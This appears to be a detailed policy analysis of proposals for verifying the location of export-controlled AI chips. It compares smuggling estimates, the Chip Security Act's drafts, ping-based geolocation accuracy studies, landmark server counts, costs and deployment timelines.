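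In October 2023, the same two authors had estimated a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their new median estimate was eleven times as high. New reporting justified an increase, but such a large jump shows how little the data constrain the estimate. They write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, a stronger claim than their simulation supports. They also admit that they focused on how smuggling could succeed rather than how it could fail.

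The case for a cheap location check holds despite most of the uncertainty about how many chips are smuggled. The 2,400 chips that passed through Malaysia cost $120 million with their servers. At that price, even 10,000 chips would be worth $500 million, while IAPS estimates that a location check would cost under $1 million. The true number matters more when officials decide how much to burden honest owners, or whether to restrict whole countries. Regular checks would also inform those decisions by replacing some of the guesswork with a list of chips whose locations could no longer be verified.

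### What the chip maker and the buyer would do

Under the procedure that Grunewald and Fist propose, most of the daily work falls to the chip maker:

1. The chip maker sends out a firmware update that adds the location check, and sets up landmark servers at key places outside China.
2. It keeps a running list of its chips and their buyers.
3. Within a month of the shipping date, the buyer uses the check to prove that the chips are not in China.
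4. The owner repeats the proof regularly.
5. If a notable batch goes missing, the chip maker investigates and informs BIS.

The owner starts each check, so neither the chip maker nor BIS could use the feature to look up a chip at will. But owners may not be free to refuse, because a chip maker could require regular proofs of location from its customers, and BIS could make them a condition of importing the chips.

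BIS could not have imposed that condition everywhere in June 2025, because it could attach the condition only to a licence. Exporters did not need one to send these chips to Malaysia or Singapore, which feature in some of the largest reported cases. Since November 2026 they have needed one, unless the buyer has a US parent. Where no licence is required, the chip maker would have to rely on its sales contracts and make its distributors pass the obligation on to their customers.

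The Malaysian case shows why the repeated proofs matter more than the first one. According to Grunewald and Fist, the chips stayed in a rented data centre for an unspecified number of weeks before they went to China. They might well have still been there for a check in the first month, and would have passed it. With monthly checks after that, the chip maker should have noticed the missing batch within about a month of its leaving. With yearly checks, the new owner could have had the chips for most of a year before the next check. Grunewald and Fist do not specify an interval, or how many chips make a batch notable.

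The chips would probably be out of reach by the time the alarm came, since BIS has little ability to investigate inside China. But the chip maker would know the missing chips' serial numbers and who had bought them, and could stop supplying that buyer and question the reseller. BIS could penalise the companies involved or restrict exports to them. The procedure is therefore better at preventing a smuggler's second shipment than the first, provided the smuggler can't return under another company's name.

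A month may be too short for some honest buyers. Chips can spend weeks in transit or wait for a data centre to open, and they can't answer a ping in the meantime. A workable rule would need a way for buyers to declare such delays, and probably inspections of chips kept in storage for a long time.

Grunewald and Fist preferred that chip makers agree on a standard protocol, so that one set of landmark servers could check every company's chips, but they were willing to let Nvidia start alone. Nvidia had an estimated 80% to 95% of the market, and all the evidence of AI chip smuggling they had found involved its products, so waiting for a common standard would have delayed checks on the chips known to be smuggled.

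### Fewer inspections and a better list

When Grunewald and Fist wrote, BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. It spent $55 million on export enforcement in 2024, while they estimated that smugglers selling 100,000 chips a year at a 30% markup would make a gross profit of about $900 million. Hiring a few more inspectors would still leave enforcement spending far below that profit.

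CNAS and IAPS wanted the buyer's proof of location in the first month to replace the visits that exporters already make after some sales, and thought location checks could "reduce or even remove" the need for them. The claim that checks could reduce visits is easier to defend, because an inspector can at least ask whether the company using a chip is the one that bought it, and a passed check doesn't show this. But inspectors could skip most of the data centres whose chips keep passing.

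Grunewald and Fist drafted a regulation to create something like the chip registry that IAPS wanted. Companies would notify BIS when controlled chips changed owner or moved, if a foreign company or place was involved. The previous owner would send a spreadsheet by the end of the month after the transfer, listing each item's serial number, the new owner, the address and whether anyone had declared the item lost. BIS would keep the reports in a database, could ask an owner to run a location check, and would record the result.

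Each measure makes up for a weakness in the other. A smuggler can give BIS a false address in Malaysia, but the chip would then have to pass a location check from there. If it fails, investigators can use the database to find the last known owner and everyone who held the chip before. However, the draft counts a move between two buildings of the same company as a change of location, and a ping that can only rule out China could not detect such a move.

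Small orders could also be left out of the database. The draft applies to more than 100 controlled items over three months. A typical AI server contains eight chips, so if each server counts as one item, the threshold is about 800 chips. The Malaysian order would have easily exceeded it. But a seller who moves 130 chips a month, the midpoint of the range in the simulation, handles only about 390 in three months, which is below the threshold. It would help if BIS added up all of a reseller's sales instead of treating each buyer separately, but the draft does not specify which method to use.

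### The Chip Security Act

Congress was already considering a mandatory version of the idea when the CNAS paper appeared. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) a month earlier, on 8 May. Within days, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which had the same basic requirement. Its original cosponsors included Bill Foster, who proposed in a talk that May to put trusted modules next to the chips.

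Cotton's bill would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on controlled AI chips, and on computers containing them, before anyone exports them or transfers them abroad. It doesn't mention pings, landmark servers or any other particular technique. It allows mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware, as well as physical security, but the techniques must be "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. That wording suits a firmware update better than a new chip design. The bill sets no standard of accuracy, which leaves Commerce to decide how good a location check has to be.

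Exporters with a licence would also have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the location in the licence application, that someone else was using it, or that anyone had tried to tamper with it. Grunewald and Fist describe this as a duty to report any chip that stops confirming it is outside countries of concern. The bill is broader than that description because a move from one permitted country to another could also count, but weaker because a missed check may not be "credible information" if a broken server could have caused it.

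The bill would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of chips, their locations and their users, much like the proposed database. Within a year, Commerce and the Defense Department would also have to study further mechanisms, including ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. If Commerce found any of these appropriate, it would have to require them within another two years. The operating licence CNAS proposed could have been a candidate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a clause to show that the Act does not require kill switches, but that clause is not in the Senate bill as Cotton introduced it.

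Like the earlier CNAS and IFP proposals, the bill offers the prospect of easier exports, though it makes no firm promise to chip makers. Its opening section suggests secure chips could allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries, and later reports to Congress would recommend which controls to relax.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended that the government explore with industry how location-verification features could keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. The plan imposed no duty on chip makers, but supporters of the Chip Security Act could cite it. Huizenga later said that his bill "directly supports" the plan, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

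### How the bill changed

Lawmakers had begun to loosen the text by then. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a set of proposed amendments dated 15 July, would extend the deadline from 180 days to one year. It would also require chips to be "secured by" the mechanisms instead of "outfitted with" them, which makes more room for safeguards outside the chip.

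The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance reports a 42–0 vote, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. The committee acted a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro indictment, which had made the bill seem more urgent.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main clauses of the committee's version. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but the quoted wording shows how far the bill had moved:

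| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House committee version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the basic requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What the mechanism must do | Implement location verification | Enable reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, as far as practicable |
| Techniques | None named | Several options, including pings and periodic on-site audits |
| What triggers a report to BIS | Credible information about a move, a different user or tampering | A mechanism's failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, with time allowed for repairs |
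| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due within one year | Due within two years |
| If Commerce finds them appropriate | It must require them | It may require them |

The reporting duty became clearer and closer to what Grunewald and Fist had described a year earlier, but the central requirement became weaker. Rehman reads it as letting Commerce choose any one of about four options, so Commerce could satisfy the law with on-site audits and never require a ping. Grunewald and Fist had proposed location checks largely because BIS has too few inspectors and smugglers can fool the ones it has.

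Rehman's main objection is that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a company could prepare for them. Random visits would help, but the Malaysian smuggler could have passed one while the chips were still there. Catching that kind of scheme takes repeated checks, which cost much less by ping than by site visit.

Industry opposition, which Newsroom America noted in November 2026, did not stop the bill. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Senate was set to add it to the annual defence bill along with two other export-control measures. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December. The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales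 to China* that Scott's approval was the last that congressional leaders needed to attach the three bills.

As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances are good. If it passes in December with the committee's deadline unchanged, Commerce will have until December 2027 to decide which kind of check to require.

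## A seven-step implementation plan drawn from interviews with academics

If the Commerce Department requires pings, someone will have to install and calibrate the servers and decide which readings are suspicious. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the interview-based plan, covers this work in more detail than the other proposals. It lists no author, publisher or date, but it must be later than CNAS's paper of 11 December 2024, which it cites.

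The plan lists seven academics whose interviews informed it: Ari Juels, Yuval Shavitt, AbdelRahman Abdou, Katharina Kohls, Nicolas Christin, Yong Liu and Zachary Weinberg. A note says that they did not write the document and that it should not be taken as their view. Four of them co-wrote studies in its reference list. But the plan relies most on a study that none of the seven worked on, *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), by Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, who were then at the blockchain company Witness Chain.

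### From rented servers to a flagged chip

The plan runs as follows:

1. The operator rents landmark servers from cloud companies. It puts more of them in countries that legally import many AI chips, and near forbidden borders.
2. The landmarks ping one another. Since the operator knows where they are, it can draw a curve that converts a delay into a greatest likely distance.
3. The chip's owner opens the data centre's firewall to the landmarks, whose messages it would normally block.
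4. The chip connects to one landmark and proves its identity with a certificate that the manufacturer installed.
5. That landmark passes the chip's network address to others near the claimed location. Each of them pings the chip about 20 times and keeps the fastest reply.
6. The landmarks convert these times into distances, sign and share the results, and calculate a region where the chip probably is.
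7. The operator repeats the check over hours or days, and flags the chip only if the readings stay suspicious.

For the first step, the plan recommends data centres with direct links to ordinary internet providers rather than those on private networks, because private networks can add delay. This may be difficult, since the largest cloud companies run their own private networks and the operator may have to rent from smaller firms.

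The third step needs the owner's help because several outside machines have to reach the chip, which security-conscious data centre operators will not like. Having the chip open every connection itself might be easier, because firewalls usually let outgoing traffic through. The plan would use legal sanctions to make owners cooperate, but would not slow or disable chips that fail the location check until the system had been thoroughly tested. Owners would also have to report when they resell or retire a chip, so that officials know why it stopped responding.

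Repeating the check does not help an honest data centre whose traffic always takes a detour, because its readings will look suspicious every day. In Sheng and colleagues' largest US test, about 5% of the honest machines still had readings consistent with a true position more than 1,000 km from the claimed one, which the researchers blamed on poor connections to neighbouring networks. A persistent bad reading is therefore weak evidence of smuggling until someone has checked the traffic's route. The plan suggests tracing that route and asking the internet provider, but it has no rule for cases where the calculated region crosses a border.

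### Why a CPU answers for the GPU

Most AI chips are too specialised to run the verification program, so the plan puts it on a CPU, the general-purpose processor that works alongside the GPU. The CPU receives the landmark's message, passes it to the GPU and sends back the GPU's signed answer.

In principle, the distance limit holds even if the CPU is dishonest. If only the GPU can sign replies, the challenge must reach the GPU before a valid reply can exist, so the CPU can only add delay. But if the CPU can also sign, the timing shows only where the CPU is. The plan therefore requires that the CPU only relay signed messages, and never produce them, copy the GPU's credentials, or use those credentials remotely.

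This adds to what officials have to trust. In the IAPS design, the program that exchanged messages with the landmarks ran on the chip. Here, it runs on a processor that the owner controls, and the GPU has to protect its key from the computer it is plugged into. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists keeping owners from reading such keys as an open research question. Newer products that combine a CPU and a GPU reduce the problem, because the two cannot be far apart.

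The plan is also vague about what the GPU signs. The GPU proves its identity when it connects, and the landmarks then send timed pings. Those pings locate the GPU only if it signs each reply, as in the basic exchange with a landmark.

The calibration does not account for the time taken by signing and relaying, because the landmarks are ordinary computers pinging one another. At fibre speed, each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the distance limit. The operator could subtract a standard processing time, but if a GPU responded faster than the standard, the calculated limit would be too short.

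### A curve instead of the speed of light

The plan replaces the exclusion test's limit, which comes from how fast a signal can travel, with a curve based on measurements. The operator plots the delay and distance between each pair of landmarks and draws the curve so that about 95% of the points fall below it. The curve gives the greatest distance the operator will accept for a given delay.

This makes the circles much smaller. In one example from Sheng and colleagues, machines that answered after 30 ms were between about 400 and 1,500 km away, whereas the fibre-speed formula allows distances up to 3,000 km. A limit of 1,500 km halves the circle's radius and cuts its area to a quarter.

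They also measured how much this helps. For each honest machine, they calculated its uncertainty, meaning how far its true position could be from its claimed one, given all the readings. With 450 landmarks and the fibre-speed limit, about 67% of machines had an uncertainty below 1,000 km. That share rose to about 85% with an older calibration method, which fits a straight line for each landmark, and to 95% with their own curve.

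Unlike the vacuum-speed limit, the curve can place a chip with a genuine signature closer to a landmark than it really is, so a diverted chip could pass by luck. If a chip's traffic behaves like the landmarks' traffic, about one reading in twenty will give a limit that is too short, typically because the message took an unusually direct route.

The plan credits Sheng and colleagues with the calibration method but leaves out about 5% of the points. Their basic curve is more cautious, running through the outermost points with none above it. They discard extreme points only in a second version, designed for landmarks that may report false locations. They then apply a correction factor (1.2 in their example), which the plan does not mention, to compensate for the honest points they discarded.

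### When one limit in twenty is wrong

Sheng and colleagues combine the landmarks' distances by working out how far the machine could be from its claimed site in each direction. For one landmark, the formula is

R = √(d² − s² sin² α) − s cos α

Here s is the distance from the landmark to the claimed site, and d is the greatest distance the landmark's curve allows. The angle α is measured from the line running from the landmark out through the claimed site.

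If s is 300 km and d is 500 km, the machine could be up to 200 km from its claimed site in the direction directly away from the landmark (α = 0°) and up to 800 km in the opposite direction (α = 180°). A second landmark 300 km from the site on the other side, with the same 500 km limit, reduces the maximum to 400 km. The machine could then be up to 200 km from the site along the line through the landmarks and up to 400 km at right angles to it. A second landmark next to the first would make little difference.

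This works only if both limits are true, and under the 95% curve each has a 5% chance of being false. For ten landmarks whose errors are independent, the chance that all ten limits hold is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

In the other 40% of cases, at least one circle leaves out the chip's real position, so the area where all ten overlap does too. With 80 landmarks, all the circles would contain the chip less than 2% of the time. Adding landmarks would make the answer look more precise but be wrong more often.

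The method therefore has to tolerate bad readings, so Sheng and colleagues keep every place covered by a large enough share of the circles. With a threshold of nine circles out of ten, the region includes the chip about 91% of the time, and with eight, about 99%. Requiring fewer circles also enlarges the region, which loses some of the precision gained from the curve.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because all the pings share the chip's own connection. If that connection is unusually good, several limits may be too short at once. Sheng and colleagues also designed the tolerance to cope with dishonest landmarks, and the plan relies on it for both purposes. An operator who sets aside two readings in ten and needs both to absorb calibration errors has no allowance left for a compromised server. The margin was small even in the US tests, from which Sheng and colleagues conclude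 that their system withstands up to 2% dishonest landmarks, with a 12% error rate in classifying false claims.

### What the accuracy studies measured

The plan reports accuracy "within a 100km radius" in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similar precision in the US with 450. The European figure comes from *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2022) and the US figure from Sheng and colleagues. Both are earlier network studies that did not test AI chips.

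| Study | Machines located | Landmarks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohls and Diaz | 943 servers in Europe | 80 other servers for each machine | Median error 60 km, average 178 km |
| Sheng and colleagues | 450 measuring devices in the US | 22 cloud servers | Uncertainty below 100 km for about 20%, below 1,000 km for about 80% |
| Sheng and colleagues | 450 measuring devices in the US | 37 cloud servers | Below 100 km for about 25%, below 1,000 km for about 85% |
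| Sheng and colleagues | 450 measuring devices in the US | 450 measuring devices | Below 100 km for about 45%, below 1,000 km for about 95% |

Kohls and Diaz used servers from Nym, a network that hides who is communicating with whom by passing traffic through several machines. They selected 943 European servers with enough measurements. For each server, they picked 80 others at random, took the fastest of 200 pings in each direction, and found the position that best fitted the results. They compared this position with the town the server's operator had named.

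Half of the estimates were more than 60 km out, and the high average means that some were out by far more. The phrase "within a 100km radius" makes a typical error sound like a guarantee. Some operators may have reported the wrong town, as Kohls and Diaz point out, so the method may be somewhat more accurate than it appears here.

The experiment did not test a fixed network of 80 landmarks either, because each server had its own random selection from an average of 902 available. However, using 40 landmarks instead of 80 changed the median error by less than half a kilometre. A regulator could also choose landmarks close to the chips and in every direction from them. Kohls and Diaz gave up that advantage because random selection makes it harder for dishonest servers to help one another.

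Their simulations are more informative about borders. With 1,000 simulated servers in fifteen European countries, the median error was 103 km and the method picked the right country 92% of the time. It confused the Netherlands with Belgium 21% of the time. In July 2025, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the Chip Security Act, wrote that pings have a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km), enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy". The simulations had a similar median error, yet the method picked the wrong country 8% of the time. A regulator who only wants to rule out China could ignore confusion between the Netherlands and Belgium, but confusing Malaysia with Singapore would matter under the rule of November 2026.

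Sheng and colleagues' results are harder to compare with these because they report uncertainty, which is a limit on the error and not the error itself. A machine with an uncertainty of 500 km may be exactly at its claimed location. Even so, fewer than half of the machines had an uncertainty of 100 km or less with 450 landmarks, so "similar precision" overstates the result.

The landmarks in that test were devices in RIPE Atlas, a worldwide measurement network run largely by volunteers. The 37 cloud servers are more like the ones an operator would rent under the plan, and they located only a quarter of the machines to within 100 km. Sheng and colleagues attribute the better result with 450 landmarks to both their number and their greater variety of internet providers. A regulator who rented many more servers from the same few cloud companies might not see as much improvement. AI Frontiers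 cites earlier research as showing good accuracy "globally" with fewer than 500 landmarks, but this test covered only the US and its neighbours.

They also had 206 devices in Mexico, Canada, Puerto Rico and Cuba claim to be in the US. All had an uncertainty above 1,000 km, so a cut-off at that distance rejected every false claim. It also rejected 5% of honest machines, or 15% counting the 37 cloud servers. Raising the cut-off to 1,500 km reduced the share of honest machines rejected to 2% with 450 landmarks, but let through about a tenth of the false claims.

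A 1,000 km cut-off would work for a chip in Kuala Lumpur, which is about 1,900 km from Hainan, but it would be useless in Seoul, which is only 390 km from China. If the US results held in South Korea, a 390 km cut-off would reject between 5% and 55% of machines that are where their owners say they are. The plan's advice to put many more landmarks in South Korea is sensible, but neither study shows how many would be enough.

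*CPV* (2015), by Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, is also in the plan's reference list and comes closer to the question a regulator would ask. It checks whether a device is inside a triangle of three servers. Lines from a point inside a triangle to its corners divide it into three smaller triangles, whose areas add up to the area of the whole. For a point outside, the sum is larger. *CPV* uses delays as the side lengths, so it does not need to convert milliseconds into kilometres. It also estimates the delay in each direction separately, which can be more accurate than halving the round trip. The plan cites the paper only for this way of estimating delay.

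In a test on machines in the US and Canada that belonged to PlanetLab, a research network, the method rejected 1,749 of 1,803 false claims made from more than 200 km away, or 97%. But the smallest triangle that worked covered as much area as a circle about 400 km in radius, roughly five times the area of South Korea. So the method would suit a large country better than a small one that borders a country where the chips are forbidden.

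### Would the results hold for GPUs in data centres?

Chips in data centres usually have better connections than the volunteers' measuring devices in these studies. This should reduce delay and make the regions smaller, but it could also make the calibrated limits wrong more often if the landmarks' connections were slower than the chips'.

The studies also left out the delay added when a message passes through a CPU, waits for a GPU to sign it and comes back. Sheng and colleagues wrote a program that signs its pings, but RIPE Atlas devices could not run it, so their US tests used ordinary unsigned pings. Kohls and Diaz used unsigned pings too.

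Geography is probably a bigger problem, because Europe and the United States have dense, well-connected networks, while much of the concern about diversion is in South-East Asia. According to the plan, providers in countries with less developed networks may send domestic traffic abroad and back, and accuracy in permitted countries "requires empirical validation". An obvious first test would be to use rented landmarks to check a few hundred GPUs at known sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and count how many appeared to be in the wrong country.

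The 2026 test of a cloud GPU in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* used a speed-of-light limit instead of the kind of calibration in the plan. The timings were consistent with the machine's true location and ruled out nine of eleven false ones. One of the 169 measuring points that responded reported a round trip of under a millisecond, which was impossible because its registered location was too far away. That location was wrong, and the researchers' method discarded the reading. The plan requires landmarks with verifiable locations to avoid such errors, since a server recorded in the wrong city would distort the calibration and every check that used it.

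Engineers have also built a rudimentary location check for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own software. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes the software's accuracy as comparable to that of other internet-based services, which is hard to convert into kilometres. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still described the secure firmware update and the network of trusted landmarks as work to be done.

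## The proposals' estimates compared: precision, servers, cost and time

The proposals put few numbers on the systems they describe. This table compares what each system would measure and how many servers it would use:

| Proposal | Type of test | Precision assumed | Landmark servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2024 | Exclusion test tied to an operating licence | Not stated | Not stated |
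| RAND, January 2024 | None: it limits a chip's use wherever the chip is | Not applicable | None |
| IAPS, 2024 | Exclusion test | 10–1,000 km, depending on the method | Several dozen at most: several per distant continent, about one per major city or subregion near China and Russia |
| CNAS, December 2024 | Exclusion test | Enough to show that a chip is not in China | Number not stated; key positions around the world |
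| IFP (Burga, in the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook), 2025 | Exclusion test | Tens to hundreds of miles | Number not stated; near the chips |
| CNAS and IAPS (Grunewald and Fist), June 2025 | Exclusion test | Not stated | Number not stated; key places outside China |
| Interview-based plan, undated | Position estimate | Median error under 100 km | Total not stated; cites studies that used 80 and 450; densest near forbidden borders |

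The next table compares what each proposal needs from the chip, what it would cost, how soon it could start and who would run it:

| Proposal | Chip features relied on | Cost | Time to deploy | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2024 | Security module, verified firmware, remote attestation | Not stated | 18 months to four years for adequate hardware security | Left open: chip maker or regulator |
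| RAND, January 2024 | Usage meter and throttle, or restricted connections | Not stated | Within a year for Petrie's firmware version | Whoever issues the licences, possibly governments and companies jointly |
| IAPS, 2024 | Secret key in protected storage, security module | Under $1 million for several years | "Near future" | Left open: chip makers or an agency such as BIS |
| CNAS, December 2024 | Attestation software for Nvidia's H100 | Under $1 million, citing IAPS | "Immediately" | Industry or government officials |
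| IFP (Burga), 2025 | Functions already on advanced chips, plus protection against tampering | Not stated | Location checks from 60 days after a rule, usage limits from ten months | Exporter and BIS |
| Grunewald and Fist, June 2025 | Features that a firmware update can add | Not stated | Not stated | Chip maker; BIS may ask for a check |
| Interview-based plan, undated | Certificate in a Trusted Platform Module, with a CPU to relay replies | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

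Five of the seven proposals have no cost figure, and the other two share one.

### A few dozen servers or several hundred

IAPS thought several dozen servers would probably be enough to run an exclusion test for the whole world. The studies behind the interview-based plan used 80 servers for each machine in Europe and 450 for each machine in the United States. These figures don't conflict, because the studies were estimating positions, which is a different task from exclusion.

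For an exclusion test, one well-connected server can cover a large area. A server in Kuala Lumpur, for example, would be about 1,900 km from the nearest part of China. The median delay is 3.1 times the minimum possible at the speed of light in a vacuum, so a typical reply from a chip within about 610 km of the server (1,900 ÷ 3.1) would show that the chip was not in China. That area includes all of peninsular Malaysia and Singapore. The reply would not show whether the chip was in Penang or Singapore, but an exclusion test does not require that.

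A position estimate does need to tell such places apart, which takes several servers around the chip.

Neither 80 nor 450 reliably indicates how many servers a regulator would need for that. Kohls and Diaz drew their 80 from a much larger network, and even with 450, Sheng and colleagues located fewer than half of their machines to within 100 km. Each accuracy test also covered only one region, so estimating positions worldwide would take many more servers. The interview-based plan suggests that better-chosen landmarks could reduce the number, citing a 2024 study co-written by Zachary Weinberg, one of the plan's seven interviewees.

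IAPS's own number is uncertain too, because it comes from "initial investigations" that the paper does not describe. IAPS also suggests making the check harder to cheat by placing many landmarks close to the chips, at several sites in each city of interest, which it expects would raise costs significantly. Four sites in each of 30 cities, for example, would require at least 120 servers, well beyond several dozen.

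### Which aims need which test

How many servers are enough depends on what officials want to know about a chip:

| Policy aim | What it takes | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a chip is not in China | Exclusion test | A few dozen for most of the world, more in places such as South Korea |
| Notice that a chip may have moved | A record of its usual delays | The same servers |
| Confirm that a chip is still in one permitted country | Position estimate, or an exclusion test for every neighbour | A dense regional network; unreliable close to a border |
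| Confirm that a chip is at its declared address | A very fast reply to a trusted machine on the site | At least one per site |
| Find an undeclared cluster of chips | Position within a few kilometres | No proposal shows how many |

The Chip Security Act began as a response to smuggling into China, and the exclusion test suits that purpose. The third aim, confirming that a chip is still in one permitted country, has become more important since the BIS rule of November 2026. Johor Bahru, a Malaysian city with many data centres, faces Singapore across a narrow strait. A method with a typical error of 60 km cannot tell the two apart, and adding servers would not help much unless some were very close to the chips. A registry and occasional visits would be more useful for detecting moves between the two than another few hundred servers.

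The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says the check would verify that a chip remains within a 50-mile (about 80 km) radius. A server would then have to receive the reply within 0.8 ms, even if the limit is based on fibre speed. At the median delay, which is 2.1 times the minimum for straight fibre, only chips within about 38 km of the server would pass. The check would therefore need a server in nearly every metropolitan area that has AI chips. The group uses the radius to argue that the check respects privacy, but a coarser check would protect privacy more. Nobody has proposed combining the 50-mile radius with IAPS's several dozen servers.

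### What $1 million buys

IAPS gives the inputs to its cost estimate in a footnote, which calls them "extremely tentative". Each server would cost $1,500–3,000 to set up and another $2,000–6,500 a year in data-centre fees and maintenance. The total is

cost = number of servers × (set-up cost + years × annual cost)

IAPS does not specify how many servers "several dozen" means or how long "several years" is. The result depends a good deal on both:

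| Network | Lowest cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|
| 36 servers for three years | $270,000 | $810,000 |
| 48 servers for three years | $360,000 | $1.08 million |
| 48 servers for five years | $552,000 | $1.7 million |
| 450 servers for three years | $3.4 million | $10.1 million |

The claim of under $1 million holds for 36 servers over three years at any price in IAPS's range. At the highest prices, $1 million would pay for 44 servers for three years or 28 for five. The 120 servers in the 30-city example would cost $900,000–2.7 million over three years.

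By IAPS's own figures, the first year's fees alone exceed the cost of buying and installing the servers at both ends of the range, although IAPS wrote that this set-up was likely the most expensive part of the project. Over three years, set-up is only 13–20% of the total. The interview-based plan expects to save a lot by renting machines from cloud companies instead of buying them, but it would do so only if the rent were well below the annual fees that IAPS assumed.

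Even a network of 450 servers would be cheap compared with what it protects. The 2,400 chips that passed through Malaysia cost $120 million with their servers, about twelve times the highest figure in the table. The trouble with the $1 million estimate is how much it leaves out:

- writing and testing the firmware, and giving every chip a key that landmark servers can recognise
- installing the update on chips already in use
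- supporting owners whose firewalls or connections block the check
- building and maintaining a chip registry
- investigating failed checks, including false alarms

Staff would quickly cost more than servers. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), its official cost estimate for the House bill, the Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees. At an average of $240,000 a year each, they would cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. One employee would cost $720,000 over three years, nearly as much as 36 servers at IAPS's highest prices.

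Those ten employees would write regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. Their listed duties do not include running landmark servers or following up failed checks. The estimate also does not distinguish between pings, on-site audits and legal attestations, any of which might satisfy the bill. The $12 million is therefore additional to the cost of the ping system.

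Like the IAPS figure, the Congressional Budget Office's estimate leaves out what Nvidia and its competitors would spend on engineering a location check. Exporters already need a licence for these chips, and under the law that governs such estimates, a new condition on a licence does not count as a mandate on business. The office also considered companies that handle the chips without needing a licence, but their only new duty would be to give the Commerce Department information on request.

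False alarms could be the largest cost. Suppose that investigating a failed check takes $5,000 of staff time and travel. Then 200 false alarms a year would cost $1 million annually. By IAPS's figures, an extra landmark server costs $2,500–7,500 a year, with the set-up cost spread over three years, so it would pay for itself by preventing one or two false alarms a year. A regulator that kept the network small to stay under $1 million might well spend more on investigations than it saved on servers.

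Who pays depends on who runs the system, and most of the proposals either leave that open or name more than one candidate. Grunewald and Fist would have the chip maker run it, which could afford to. They put Nvidia's sales and administrative spending at $4.4 billion in fiscal year 2024, about 20 times the budget of BIS. Even 450 servers at the highest prices would cost less than 0.1% of that spending each year. But a company that investigates its own customers has a conflict of interest, so the government would probably have to pay somebody to check its work.

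### One estimate in two papers

CNAS wrote in December 2024 that researchers had estimated the cost of software-only location verification at less than $1 million. The endnote cites only Brass and Aarne's paper for IAPS, and CNAS did no calculation of its own, so the two papers contain only one independent estimate of this cost.

The people involved also had ties to each other. Brass and Aarne thank Tim Fist, who became the lead author of the CNAS paper, for discussion and input. The CNAS paper thanks Aarne for feedback, and Tao Burga worked on it during a fellowship at IAPS. None of this is improper, and the citation openly gives the number's source. But nobody outside this small group had tested the figure before a second institute used it in recommendations to policymakers.

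The estimate also lost its qualifications as it was repeated. The IAPS footnote covers only servers. The same paper's summary puts the likely cost of setting up and maintaining "a solution of this kind" for several years at under $1 million, and that phrase seems to mean the whole system. CNAS then wrote that location verification could be "implemented" for that amount, leaving out the number of years and the word "tentative". Someone who read only the CNAS paper could reasonably conclude that $1 million would also cover the chip makers' work.

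Later papers neither repeat the figure nor offer a better one. Grunewald and Fist call location checks cost-effective without estimating their cost. They also write that BIS could create their proposed database of exported chips with no change to its budget, although someone would have to build it, read the reports and follow up on missing ones. In the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, Burga likewise promises results "without additional government spending". But his plan would give BIS new certificates, and perhaps monthly checks, to review, and he describes the agency as chronically underfunded and understaffed. The plan could avoid extra spending only if chip makers did nearly all the work or BIS stopped doing something else.

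### From "immediately" to four years

The estimates of how soon all this could happen range from no time at all to four years. Most of the gap disappears once each estimate is matched with the part of the system it refers to:

| Time | Source | What would be ready or required |
|---|---|---|
| "Immediately" | CNAS, December 2024 | A country-level location check |
| 60 days after a rule | Burga | Location checks that qualify a chip for easier exports |
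| 180 days after enactment | Senate bill, May 2025 | A legal requirement for location checks on exported chips |
| Three months, six months, within a year | Petrie | Firmware licensing: a proof of concept, a sturdier version, deployment |
| Ten months after a rule | Burga | Limits on what a chip can be used for |
| 18 months to four years | CNAS, January 2024 | Adequate hardware security |
| "Years of R&D" | Burga | Secure versions of some other mechanisms |

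The short time estimates are for location checks that use software and existing chip functions, and the longest are for protecting a chip from an owner who attacks it physically. CNAS's two papers are therefore consistent. In January 2024 CNAS estimated how long the hardware would take to become secure enough for its whole licensing system, and in December it recommended starting with the one mechanism that seemed to need the least new hardware.

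Several entries are deadlines or start dates rather than forecasts. Burga's 60 days and ten months mark when BIS's requirements would take effect, and a chip maker that needed longer could apply later. The Senate bill's six-month deadline was for the Commerce Department. The July House draft and an amendment dated 29 August 2025 and filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) both allowed a year for the location requirement. The amendment set the same deadline for the duty to report diversion. Because the technology still had to be feasible on the day of enactment, the extra six months would give companies more time to install a location check that already worked, but not to invent a new one.

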